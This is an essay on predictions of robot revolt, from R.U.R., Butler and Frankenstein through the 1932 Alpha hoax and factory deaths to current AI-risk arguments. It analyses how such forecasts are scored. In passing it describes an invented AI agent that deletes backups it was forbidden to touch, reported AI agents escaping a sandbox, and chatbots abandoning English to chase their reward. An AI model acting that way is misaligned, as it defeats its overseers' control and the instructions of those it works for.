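# Predictions of robot uprising since R.U.R. and how the public has judged them

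## What counts as a prediction of machine revolt?

A prediction of machine revolt is a claim that machines will one day turn on the people who made them or escape their control. Mary Shelley and Samuel Butler wrote early versions of the idea in the nineteenth century, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek wrote about a revolt of robots in *R.U.R.* (1920), and scientists have issued warnings since the 1950s. In 2026, public alarm about such a revolt became widespread after a series of incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI).

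It is hard to say whether predictions of machine revolt have come true, partly because the word "prediction" covers very different kinds of statements. A forecast that machines will revolt by a given year fails if that year passes without a revolt. A warning that they may revolt someday is not refuted by a decade without one, and a film plot cannot fail in this sense at all. It therefore helps to sort the statements by kind before scoring them.

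### Four kinds of statement

An uprising story is a fictional or journalistic account in which machines deliberately turn on people. The *Terminator* films, in which an artificial superintelligence called Skynet sends robots to gun people down, are probably the best-known example.

A loss-of-control warning is a claim that people may become unable to stop or correct AI systems, whether or not those systems feel any hostility. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) compare what AI systems can do with how well developers, governments and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if the systems' abilities grow faster than the means of control, but they add that this alone does not make control inadequate, since it may have been more than adequate at the start. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London thinktank, Eden (2016)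 found that nearly all the scientifically informed accounts of the danger attribute it to indifference and reject malice. He compared it to the extinction of the sea mink, which hunters wiped out without intending to exterminate it.

A capability forecast, such as "Artificial superintelligence will arrive by about 2045", predicts what AI will be able to do by some date. It implies very little about whether machines will revolt. Some writers Eden surveyed expected superintelligence around then and feared for human existence. Others, who expected people to merge with their technology, looked forward to the end of disease and hunger.

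A catastrophe forecast predicts that AI will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made one in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not mean the title as hyperbole, according to a passage quoted in Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*.

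A forecast that AI will cause human extinction need not predict a revolt. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill everyone by who, if anyone, intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Only the category in which the AI intends it resembles *The Terminator*.

People often confuse the four kinds. Eden complained that critics of AI risk research attack the plots of films, and sometimes attribute those plots to authors who have taken care to reject them. People also make the opposite mistake of treating an accurate capability forecast as evidence for whatever catastrophe its author also expected. A forecaster who correctly predicts the year a computer beats the world chess champion may still be wrong about everything that comes after.

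### The four claims inside a catastrophe forecast

A full catastrophe forecast of the revolt type makes four claims at once, and a reader can check each of them separately:

1. Ability: machines become able enough to do great damage.
2. Misalignment: they act against their makers' wishes, because what they pursue does not match what those makers intend.
3. Failed control: people do not stop them in time.
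4. Great harm: mass death, extinction or a permanent loss of human control follows.

In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a shorter version of the argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They describe four ways humanity could survive. Technical progress may stall, or humanity may ban the research, and either would make the ability claim false. The systems may have goals that do not lead them to destroy us, in which case they are not misaligned in the way that matters. Or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems, and so keep control of them.

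None of these survival stories covers the last step, from failed control to great harm. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that this step needs its own argument. A financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster does not kill everyone, because populations are scattered, their circumstances differ and some people may adapt. Anyone who forecasts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover and a lasting loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even if people lived in perfect material comfort.

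An invented example shows why the separation matters. A shipping company tells an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions on computers to reach a goal) to cut the company's data storage bill without touching the backups. The agent deletes the backups because that is the fastest way to cut the bill. An engineer notices, revokes the agent's access and restores the files from a second copy, and the company loses an afternoon of work.

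This event confirms the misalignment claim, at least for this system and this sort of task, because the agent did what its owners had forbidden. It is mild evidence against the forecast on control, since somebody stopped the agent within hours. It doesn't test the claim about great harm, because it didn't show whether a much more capable system, with no engineer watching, could kill people on a large scale.

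A little arithmetic shows how far such an event should move anyone. The probability of the whole forecast is a product of four conditional probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(M, given A) × P(F, given A and M) × P(H, given A, M and F)

Here A, M, F and H stand for ability, misalignment, failed control and great harm. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer's figures before the incident were 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.04, or 4%. If the observer becomes certain of misalignment because of the deleted backups, that figure rises from 0.5 to 1 and the product doubles to 8%, a real increase but still far from proof. If the observer also halves the figure for failed control because of the engineer's quick work, the product returns to 4%. One newspaper reader might remember the deletion and another the rescue, and they would form opposite impressions of the incident even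 though the observer's overall forecast had not changed.

The calculation covers only one route to disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller AI-caused harms weaken economic and political structures until a shock causes irreversible collapse. That could happen without any machine disobeying people, so a count of disobedient AI agents would be the wrong evidence to collect.

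### Dates and conditions

A dated prediction contains two claims, that something will happen and when, so it can be wrong about the date alone. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2045 is wrong if superintelligence first arrives in 2050.

A prediction without a date cannot be tested by waiting for a deadline to pass. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in June 1863 by The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler declared that the supremacy of machines over the world was simply a question of time. The 160-odd years since then do not refute him, because he never said how long it would take. If he had written "within a century", his prediction would have failed. A long wait can weaken the claim that an event is near much more than the claim that it will happen eventually.

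Conditional predictions are even harder to refute. "If we build it without safeguards, disaster will follow" is false only if people build the machine without safeguards and no disaster follows. Until someone builds it, the prediction is untested. If someone does and all goes well, the forecaster can reply that this was not yet the kind of machine they meant, or that some safeguard prevented disaster. Nobody could confirm a forecast of human extinction after the event, because there would be no survivors.

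Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no observation could show Yudkowsky and Soares's doom argument to be false. They have a stake in the dispute, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and open by noting that their critics expect its work to destroy the world. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned 1*, accepts that such arguments are unfalsifiable but denies that this makes them wrong. An untestable claim may indeed be true, but its author can earn no credit for it until he or she says what we should expect to see before the predicted event. The four claims help here because evidence about ability, misalignment and control can come in long before any catastrophe, even though nobody can run the whole forecast as an experiment.

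The condition in a prediction is also easy to omit when retelling it. The reviewer in Reason takes Yudkowsky and Soares to believe that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. But the reviewer also describes their book as a proposal to outlaw the research, which would have little point if the outcome were inevitable. The "if" in their title also affects how the prediction is scored. If the world bans such machines and survives, its survival won't be evidence against the prediction.

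### When a story becomes a forecast

A story becomes a forecast only when someone, whether the author or a later reader, presents it as an account of what will happen. A novelist who writes about London flooding has not predicted a flood, so the novel is not wrong if the city stays dry. Critch and Tsimerman do not go quite as far as forecasting. They tell stories of extinction to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they present the events as possible, not inevitable. Such stories can illustrate how an outcome might happen, but they cannot show that it is likely. Later readers often turn a story into a forecast long after its author has died. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, credits Butler and Čapek with having recognised the danger in fiction before computer scientists warned of it.

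In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and recoils from it. The creature is flesh and blood, as the historian Stephen Mihm pointed out in the Taipei Times in 2023, not a machine. It is stronger than its maker, and it turns violent because everyone it meets rejects it: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." Shelley lays much of the blame on Victor, who comes to see that a creator owes duties to what he has made. The book's forecast of catastrophe is Victor's, and it is conditional. Having promised the creature a mate, he reflects that she might refuse to honour a bargain made before she existed, and that the pair might breed "a race of devils" that would threaten humanity's survival. He tears her unfinished body to pieces. The preface disclaims any "serious faith" that someone could create such a being.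 Percy Bysshe Shelley wrote that preface as if in Mary's voice, according to Romantic Circles' note on the *Preface*.

Butler's letter reads far more like a forecast. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier, and Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing much faster than plants or animals ever had. He concluded that people were creating their own successors. In the letter, the machines win without a revolt, because more and more people spend their lives tending them. Humans end up in the position of horses and dogs, kindly treated and probably better off, since the machines will still need someone to feed and repair them. Butler called for every machine to be destroyed, adding that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. It is unclear how seriously he meant any of this. He expanded the letter into the machine chapters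 of *Erewhon*, his 1872 satirical novel about a country that has halted and reversed the development of machines for fear that they will become conscious. Some reviewers took those chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense. In the second preface, Butler denied it, admitted that he had preferred not to explain himself, and described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" that fitted a book he would not name. He would hardly have called the argument that if he believed it, so *TASRA* may be crediting him for a danger he invented to make a point about bad reasoning.

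## What did R.U.R. predict, and how was it understood?

Čapek published *R.U.R.* in 1920, and it was first staged in January 1921. The play introduced the word "robot", and by its end robots have killed all but one of the people on Earth. In the autumn of 2026, several writers credited Čapek with foreseeing the dangers of AI. He would probably have objected, since in 1935 he publicly refused any responsibility for the idea that machines could rebel.

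### The plot

R.U.R. stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers on a remote island and ships them all over the world. The robots are made from a substance that behaves like living tissue but has a different chemistry. A scientist, old Rossum, discovered it and set out to make a human being from it to prove that God was unnecessary. After ten years he had made a man that lived for three days. His nephew, young Rossum, saw a business in the discovery. He left out whatever a worker doesn't need, such as happiness and the ability to play the violin. The factory now has vats for livers and brains and a mill for spinning nerves. "The best sort of worker is the cheapest worker," says Harry Domin, the managing director. A robot costs 120 dollars with its clothes, does the work of two and a half people and lasts twenty years at most.

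Domin is talking to Helena Glory, who has come on behalf of a League of Humanity to free the robots. She mistakes his robot typist for a human and his fellow managers for robots. The managers assure her that robots want nothing. Occasionally a robot smashes what it is holding or grinds its teeth. The managers consider this a production fault, but Helena sees it as a sign of a soul. Dr Gall, the head of research, is working on nerves for pain, because robots that feel none keep injuring themselves. Domin promises that within ten years everything will be free and nobody will have to work. By the end of the scene he has pressured Helena into marrying him.

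Ten years later, human workers have risen against the robots and smashed them, and the robots, armed for their own defence, have killed many people. Governments have bought robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have massacred more than 700,000 people on their commander's orders, and that no births have been recorded for a week. Gall's only explanation for this is that people no longer seem to be needed. Alquist, the head of construction, blames a life without work or pain. When Helena asks why nobody halts production, Gall answers that people would lynch anyone who tried, and that it may be too late to go back. She burns old Rossum's manuscript, which contains the formula for making robots, hoping the factory will have to close.

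That same morning the revolt reaches the island. Domin has known for a week that robots in Le Havre had formed a union and appealed to robots worldwide, but he believes the danger is over. He wants a factory in every country to make "national robots" of different colours and languages, trained to hate one another so that they can never unite. Then a ship brings a manifesto in which the robots declare man their enemy and call on all robots to kill men and women alike, then return to work. The robots surround the house. The managers decide to trade the manuscript for their lives, but find that it has been burned. Busman, the commercial director, runs out with half a billion in cash and cheques to buy the robots off, and dies on the fence his colleagues have electrified. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom their leader, Radius, spares because he works with his hands.

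Seton Hill University's *RUR* summarises the last act, in which the robots find they cannot make more robots. Another leader, Damon, has himself cut open so that Alquist, now the last man alive, can search for the secret of life. The search fails, but two robots, Primus and a second Helena, have fallen in love. Alquist names them Adam and Eve and sends them out into the world.

### What causes the revolt?

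The managers argue about this during the siege. Gall confesses that over three years he secretly changed the "irritability" of a few hundred robots, knowing it might lead to something like this. Helena says she begged him to do it. She was afraid the robots would hate people, and thought they would hate less if they were more like us. "Nobody could hate man as much as man!" Domin replies. Busman then calculates that there is about one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and concludes that the alteration hardly matters. He thinks the company made too many robots, because customers everywhere kept ordering them. Gall also blames European governments for teaching robots to fight, and Alquist blames science, the shareholders and himself.

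Busman's arithmetic is less decisive than he thinks, because a few leaders can start a revolution. Radius is one of Gall's altered robots, and Gall sold Damon, the best of them, to a firm in Le Havre, where the union began. According to the synopsis in Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, the altered robots were the ringleaders. Bolton (2024), in *Prove You're Not a Robot*, thinks the original leaves it unclear how much Gall's work contributed and how much the robots evolved by themselves. Čapek lets each character offer an explanation and doesn't confirm any of them, so even if he meant the play as a warning, it is hard to name one thing he was warning against.

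### The word and the first audiences

Karel Čapek's brother Josef came up with the word "robot". Karel recalled in 1933 that he had thought of calling his artificial workers *Labori* but found it bookish, so he asked Josef, who was painting at the time. "Then call them Robots," Josef muttered with a brush in his mouth. Many dictionaries derive the word from *robota*, the labour that a serf owed to his lord, which the Austrian Empire abolished after the revolutions of 1848. Bolton points out that the anecdote does not quite support this, since Josef may only have been swapping a Latin root for a Slavic one. But Karel, at least, had been thinking about forced labour. In a book review in May 1920, he used *robota* alongside "slavery" in a passage on machines as slaves of iron.

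*R.U.R.* premiered by accident in the provincial town of Hradec Králové on 2 January 1921. The National Theatre in Prague had postponed its production until later in the month, but the local amateur dramatic society ignored instructions to wait. Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own* reports that the National Theatre fined the amateurs heavily and that the first review, in a local paper, called the play and its performance "quite impressive".

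The Theatre Guild opened its season with R.U.R. at the Garrick Theatre in New York on 9 October 1922. Blackbird's *Producer's Note* (2022) reprints extracts from the New York reviews that accompanied the 1923 American edition. The publisher had reason to choose favourable ones, but they still show what the critics thought the play was about. Alexander Woollcott of the New York Herald called it "murderous social satire". The critic of The Call, a socialist newspaper, praised it as a satire on mechanised civilisation and industrial society. None of the extracts treats it as a prophecy about robots.

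R.U.R. opened in London at St Martin's Theatre in 1923. *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923), a review in The Spectator, found the play thrilling as melodrama but thin as a play of ideas. It complained at length that Helena was tiresome and kept interrupting the adventure. It also found the burned formula hard to believe, arguing that a firm that made robots by the hundred thousand would surely own a hundred printed copies, and that nobody could write a tragedy about Mr Ford losing the formula for his cars. The Czech text has two copies, still far fewer than the review expected. The review also gave another cause for the revolt, the robots' pain nerves.

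The historian Tobias Higbie, whom NPR interviewed for Michigan Public's *A play about the revolt of human workers* (2025), believes most audiences thought the robots stood for human workers who might overthrow their masters, as workers seemed to have done in Russia in 1917. His view fits the notice in The Call and the plot, which includes a union and an appeal to the robots of the world. But he is generalising, and some spectators read the play quite differently.

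### The debate of June 1923

On 21 June 1923, the writer G. K. Chesterton, the naval officer and member of parliament Joseph Kenworthy, and the playwright George Bernard Shaw argued about what R.U.R. meant before a full house at St Martin's Theatre. The Spectator (1923) reported the discussion in a single paragraph.

Chesterton assumed the play was about industry and capitalism. He made fun of Richard Cobden and John Bright, the Victorian free-trade campaigners, as "rollicking blades" who had committed their country to a course without knowing where it would lead. In his view, they had not suspected that an over-mechanised society might end with a "super-Robot" producing exactly what it liked and starving everybody else out. He thought the people would then rise up and remove it. This nearly reverses Čapek's plot, because the rebels are human.

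Kenworthy found lessons in the play about the madness of war and the need for internationalism. As evidence, he cited the scientists' alarmed attempt to break up the robots' unity, presumably meaning Domin's scheme for national robots. The Spectator names Shaw as a speaker but reports none of his remarks.

Čapek replied to his London critics in the Saturday Review that they had paid too much attention to one of his devices, and that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots". Jordan quotes more of the reply in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. Čapek explained that old Rossum stood for the scientific materialism of the nineteenth century, and young Rossum for the modern scientist, who sees an experiment merely as a step towards production. He added that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands."

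Čapek's explanation of young Rossum and Busman's speech about the flood of orders both suggest that he meant that last sentence to be about industry at least as much as robots. If so, he was describing the world of 1923. He wrote that the product has already escaped, and he had just lived through a war fought with machine-made and chemical weapons that appalled him. A modern reader who sees the sentence alone may well take it as a warning about losing control of AI.

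### Čapek disowns the metal robot

In the first productions the robots looked human, because the plot requires that Helena cannot tell them from the managers. By 1929 a New York production had put them in shiny metal breastplates and riveted helmets. Higbie notes that by the 1930s people feared losing their jobs to machinery more than they feared revolutionary workers, and robots came to represent machines.

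Čapek put up with this until he read that a Moscow studio had filmed a story in which mechanical robots, driven by electromagnetic waves, trample the world underfoot. He protested in the newspaper Lidové noviny on 9 June 1935, in a column later published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996). Writing in the third person, he insisted that his robots were the work of chemistry and had no cogwheels. He had been thinking of enzymes, hormones and emulsions that behave in some ways like living matter. He said he had imagined a different material in which life might have evolved, but had not presumed to create life. His robots became fully alive only when they acquired souls, which he admitted took "considerable inaccuracy and mysticism".

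He then refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that "life, love, or rebellion could ever awaken in their cogwheels". He felt that anyone who believed this either greatly overrated mechanics or insulted life. He had written about rebellious robots to protest against the "mechanical superstition" of the age, and the public had responded by falling in love with mechanical robots. He concluded that he could claim only the honour of having been defeated.

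Čapek's column about his intentions, written fourteen years after the play, does not settle what the play means. It is also a little unfair to the audience, because the play itself gave spectators reason to think of robots as machines. Domin compares making a robot to making a petrol engine and tells Helena that "you don't kill a machine", while Gall says that his altered robots "stopped being machines". Still, the column is the closest Čapek came to saying what real machines would do, and he said they would never revolt.

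### Did the play foresee AI?

In September 2026, amid widespread alarm about AI, writers began to rediscover the play. *It's Nothing New* (Common Dreams, 2026), whose author had played Radius in a college production, said it had accurately predicted the present crisis. Three days later, Jeff Peck's *Killer robots turn technological utopia into deadly dystopia* (Independent Australia) said it had accurately predicted "today's concerns" about AI. In *More Than a Century Ago, He Saw AI*, Lessenberry (2026) recalled the play after hearing that the AI researcher Jacob Coxon thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years. In November, *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) presented it as a play about economics.

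These are vindication claims, statements made after an event that it proved an earlier warning right. They are hard to defend if the play is judged as a dated forecast. Old Rossum makes his discovery in 1932, and The Spectator's reviewer placed the factory scenes between 1950 and 1960, but no such robots existed by then. According to Alexander, the first robot with a real job, the Unimate, started at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961 and was a single arm that pulled hot metal parts from a press. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once we know it, makes it easy to remember the revolt in Čapek's play and forget that his robots were made of artificial protoplasm. A fairer test ignores the dates and compares the main steps of the story with what has happened since.

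The profit motive is in the play's text. Busman boasts that factories which do not buy robots go bankrupt, and Alquist says that humanity is about to perish for the sake of dividends. Alexander's comparison with today's makers of humanoid robots is reasonable. One of them, Agility Robotics, reports more than $300 million in committed orders from customers including Amazon. But Čapek did not need foresight to write about the profit motive, because the engineer Frederick Taylor had published his *Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911, factories were adopting assembly lines, and employers were already looking for the cheapest worker.

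The robots in the play never demand a wage, although Alexander also describes them as a workforce that never demands one "until it does". Helena wants them paid, and a manager asks her what they would buy. The robot Radius instead wants to be "the master of people".

Common Dreams summarizes the play as a warning against pursuing a techno-utopia without first considering the implications. This fits the company but not quite Domin, who has considered them. In the first scene he tells Helena that terrible things may happen on the way to abundance, and after the wars he says he expected them. He shouts "The Devil take their dividends!" at Alquist because he wanted to free people from drudgery. His mistake is thinking that this goal justifies any harm.

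The play's depiction of dependence on robots only partly matches the present. In the play, nobody needs to work any more, and stopping the supply of robots has become unthinkable. Alexander concedes that humanoid robots in 2026 are mostly still performing, and that the automation now changing company payrolls consists of wheeled machines, mechanical arms and software. The idea of dependence on machines was also not new in 1920. Samuel Butler had described people bound to the service of their machines in 1863. The end of human births in the play probably has a local origin. Engelsberg Ideas notes that the Czech birth rate had fallen after the First World War and that eugenicists were warning of a feeble nation.

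Gall's deliberate alteration of the robots seems only a partial match for misalignment. Helena hoped the change would prevent hatred, and it seems to have caused hatred instead, but the robots turn on people because they have become like them. Lessenberry quotes the robot who explains this to Alquist: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you want to be like men." That is a joke at the expense of men, much as in Frankenstein, where the creature learns its violence from the people who reject it. The scientifically informed warnings that Eden surveyed in 2016 were mostly about AI that is indifferent to people, and they would apply even if no machine ever came to resemble a person.

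Čapek's robots organise, publish their aims and kill out of hatred. Alexander mentions AI agents at OpenAI that escaped their sandbox, the closed computing environment for testing them. Getting past that control is serious, but it is not a declaration of war on humanity. The play is closer to present worries about military AI, because in it governments put robots into their armies and a commander orders the great massacre before the robots give any orders of their own. On this point, Kenworthy may have been the best reader of the three at St Martin's.

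No event of 2026 can confirm the human extinction in *R.U.R.* Peck's claim that the play predicted today's *concerns* avoids this problem, since people do now worry about AI destroying humanity. But it is a much smaller claim than it sounds. Jordan argues that the play helped set the tone for later robot stories, up to HAL 9000 and *The Terminator*. People who grew up with those stories will naturally recognise their fears in the play, whether or not Čapek knew anything about the future.

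## Why did newspapers report robot revolts that never happened?

In September 1932, eleven years after the first performance of *R.U.R.*, American newspapers reported that a robot had shot its inventor. In fact, a gun had gone off early and burned the hand of Harry May, an Englishman who exhibited the steel robot, Alpha, to paying audiences. Most false reports of robot revolts since then also began with a real but less dramatic event that people retold as an act of disobedience.

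### Alpha and the gun

The King Country Chronicle, a New Zealand paper, printed one of the most sober accounts of the accident, *Shot by Robot* (1932). May was showing a crowd at an electrical exhibition in Brighton how Alpha fired a gun. He was loading a blank cartridge, with his hand near a hole in the barrel that let the gas escape, when the gun went off. Several people screamed, and May calmed them despite severe pain. He could not explain the accident, except to suggest that someone in the audience might have said something that affected the mechanism.

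Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)* retells the version that ran across the United States. Alpha sits holding a pistol while May sets up a target across the room. Without any order, the robot gets up, takes a step forward and raises the pistol. May shouts at it to drop the gun and sit down. It fires, shattering the bones in his hand, then obeys him and returns to its chair. "I always had a feeling that Alpha would turn on me some day," May tells people as a doctor treats him. Gizmodo's writer could find only one newspaper with the tamer version, and even that one had the headline "Maker Is Shot by Robot He Invented". The King Country Chronicle's headline and first sentence also said the robot shot May, so anyone who read no further would not have learned that it was an accident.

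Alpha probably could not have done what the American papers described. When May brought it to Macy's department store in New York two years later, Time's *Science* column reported that its feet were bolted to the platform and that wires ran from it to control cabinets behind the stage. It could stand up by pivoting at the knees and waist, but it could hardly have stepped towards anyone. May claimed that Alpha recognised spoken commands by their changes in pitch. *Alpha*, a page on David Buckley's website about the history of robots, dismisses this as showmanship. It points out that the robot answers ordinary speech in a 1934 newsreel, which equipment of the time could not have handled reliably, and concludes that a hidden assistant almost certainly worked the controls, which would mean that Alpha could not act on its own.

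May himself was partly to blame for the legend. Alpha usually said "Mind, or I will blow your hand off" while he loaded the gun, and according to the King Country Chronicle it was saying this when the accident happened. May promised to continue the demonstrations because otherwise it would look as if Alpha "had become my master". The injury also became worse in his telling. Slate's *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011) describes a minor burn on the hand, but in 1934 May told Time that the shot had blasted the skin off his arm from wrist to elbow. He added that Alpha had once lowered its arm unexpectedly and put an assistant in hospital. Alpha was also used to promote products, giving a minute-long speech at Macy's on the virtues of toast from the store's electric toasters, and the idea that it might turn on its owner presumably made it a better attraction.

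### How the story grew

On 27 September 1932, the Ruston Daily Leader, a small Louisiana paper, ran an editorial on the shooting, which is reprinted in Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)*. In this early version, Alpha raises the gun too soon and shoots May in the hand, but it does not walk or defy any orders. The editorial begins cautiously, with a fable that "came very close to coming true", and mentions Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which it wrongly describes as a book about a mechanical man. A few paragraphs later, it drops nearly all its caution: "Life has imitated art once more. A robot has shot its master."

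The next day the Sandusky Star Journal in Ohio carried an editorial by Bruce Catton. Slate treats this as a second paper drawing the same comparison, but its quotation from Catton matches the Louisiana editorial almost word for word, so both papers were probably printing one syndicated column. Someone who read both could easily have mistaken them for two independent judgements. This is how an availability cascade works. A belief gains plausibility because people repeat it, whether or not it is true.

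By October, newspapers had added scenery and dialogue to the story. The Salt Lake Tribune's version opened with "It was going to be a very scientific evening" and ended by discussing how recent science fiction about robots was coming true. io9's *The "true story" of a robot who shot his creator in 1932* calls it a confabulation of fiction and reality.

In 1963 the second issue of the comic book *Magnus, Robot Fighter* included a mostly sensible page of text about real robots. It explained that thermostats and parking meters were robots too, although they looked nothing like the iron giants in films. But the comics blog post *A Robot Did What?* (2012) points out that the page closed with a version of the Alpha story in which the robot had an iron club and the inventor died. One of the blog's readers was reminded of a story by the brothers Otto and Earl Binder, in which a heavy object falls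 on an inventor and kills him, and his housekeeper instantly assumes that his robot murdered him. The Binders' story is closer to what happened in Brighton than most of the news reports were.

### The Depression and the musicians' robot

Slate says people were willing to believe the story because of the Great Depression. By 1933 US unemployment had reached nearly 25%, leaving 13 million people out of work, and "robot" was a convenient new word for the machines that seemed to have taken their jobs. Gizmodo cites an estimate from the writer Virginia Postrel that by the end of the Depression about a quarter of jobless Americans blamed automation for their unemployment.

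American readers had also been seeing a villainous robot in their newspapers for two years. Films with recorded sound had put theatre orchestras out of work, and in October 1929 the American Federation of Musicians began an advertising campaign against such films. The first advertisement, which Time described that week, showed a robot brutally plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. Joseph Weber, the union's president, estimated that 10,000 musicians had lost their jobs. Later advertisements showed the robot feeding instruments into a meat grinder and nursing a baby. In one, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, the union called the robot the "monstrous offspring of modern industrialism".

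Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) reports that the union planned to spend $500,000 on advertisements in 617 American and Canadian newspapers, and that by the end of 1931 it had spent about $1.1 million on some 40 of them. The union also invited readers to join a Music Defense League. In March 1930 it announced that 1,785,229 people had joined in sixty days, but people kept watching sound films.

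The union was right to fear for its members' jobs. By the end of the campaign, more than 80% of the musicians in the industry were out of work. But the "robot" in the advertisements was a soundtrack, which theatre owners chose because it was cheaper. The union knew this, and Weber objected in 1931 to mechanical music "used as a profiteering instrument". The cartoons still blamed a malicious machine for the employers' decision. The reports about Alpha were similarly misleading, because they presented an accident as the robot's deliberate act.

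Unemployment and two years of wicked robots in the newspapers may plausibly have made the Alpha story easier to believe. But this is an inference from the timing, and some evidence counts against it. Few of the editorial writers and columnists who discussed the musicians' campaign thought it could work. The Capital Times of Madison, Wisconsin, found the robot's music just as acceptable as that of most local orchestras. The comparison with Frankenstein also did not depend on American unemployment. On the same day as the Ruston editorial, the Rotorua Morning Post in New Zealand published *Monster That Man Has Made* (1932), which imagined a robot mind turning into the "murderous, uncontrollable monster" of the old story.

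Some readers may have enjoyed being frightened. The Ruston editorial compares tales of steel monsters to ghost stories and mentions the "cold chills" they give. Slate's subtitle calls the mood of the 1930s "hysteria", which seems too strong. Two years after Alpha supposedly tried to kill its owner, Macy's used it to advertise toasters, and the store's only precaution was to forbid blank cartridges. In 1935 it appeared, still with its pistol, at a world's fair in San Diego.

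### Deaths in factories

Real robots have killed people, but these deaths had nothing to do with revolt. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, is usually described as the first person killed by a robot. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he went up to the third level of an automated storage area on 26 January 1979 to investigate a malfunction. A transfer vehicle, a cart that moved parts in and out of the racks, struck him from behind and crushed him. The Computer History Museum's *Robot Kills Auto Worker*, which dates the death a day earlier, reports his family's claim that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near.

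The family sued Litton, the company that had designed and built the system. After deliberating for two and a half hours, a jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of implied warranty and awarded the family $10 million. Litton settled for less without admitting fault. It then tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had failed to send Williams for training and had let him enter the storage area with the protective lockout off. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against Litton. The court decided the case on indemnity and workers' compensation law, so it did not have to decide whether Litton's allegations about Ford were true. In ten years of litigation, the parties argued about design, warnings, training and a switch, and the case never depended on whether the machine had intended harm.

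Kenji Urada died at a Kawasaki plant in Japan in 1981. He had reportedly climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot that was still running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. In *Robots Are Already Killing People*, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) repeat the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's explanation that the robot determined that pushing Urada was "the most efficient way to eliminate the threat". This is very misleading, because a factory robot of 1981 repeated the movements its operators had programmed. It had no concept of a threat and probably could not detect that a man was there.

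In 2015 a robot at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, grabbed a 22-year-old contractor who was helping to set it up and crushed him against a metal plate. Volkswagen initially blamed human error. *Asimov's Laws Violated*, a post on the science fiction news site File 770, quotes The Guardian's opening words, "A robot has killed a contractor", and blames the verb "killed" for turning an industrial accident into an internet sensation.

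It is accurate to say that a robot killed someone, just as an avalanche can kill a skier. "Kill" can describe a cause or a deliberate act, and people usually know which from the subject of the sentence. With a robot they may not, because they have met so many fictional robots with motives. Other details can also suggest intent. IBTimes UK's *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed a Man then Kept Working Over Him*, a 2026 retelling of Williams's death, describes the machine's "silent, unyielding force". The robot kept working because nothing in the system could detect the body, but this detail makes it sound merciless.

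The term "human error" can mislead too, since it tends to put the blame on the person who died. In 1985 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, cited Urada's death and attributed most robot accidents to human error, as Reuters' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns* reported. But it also asked designers to build in protection for workers. Two years later a Japanese official counted ten deaths in nine years, six of them when robots made unexpected movements, such as turning left instead of right, according to the Associated Press' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*. Schneier and Ottenheimer report 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017. These deaths are good evidence that powerful machines need fences, sensors and off switches, but not for the misalignment claim in a catastrophe forecast, because no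 machine was pursuing a goal of its own.

### The chatbots and the drone

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook published an experiment in which two chatbots bargained over books, hats and balls. The researchers gave each bot its own values for the items and hid them from the other bot. They first trained the bots on negotiations between people, then had them practise against each other and rewarded each one according to the value of the items it won. The reward did not depend on proper English, and when both bots learned at once, their messages drifted into repetitive strings such as "to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they let only one bot learn at a time.

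By the end of July, news outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented a language that their makers could not understand. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The headlines also left out the interesting part of the experiment, a small, harmless case of misalignment in which the bots pursued the score they were given and dropped something their makers wanted but had not rewarded.

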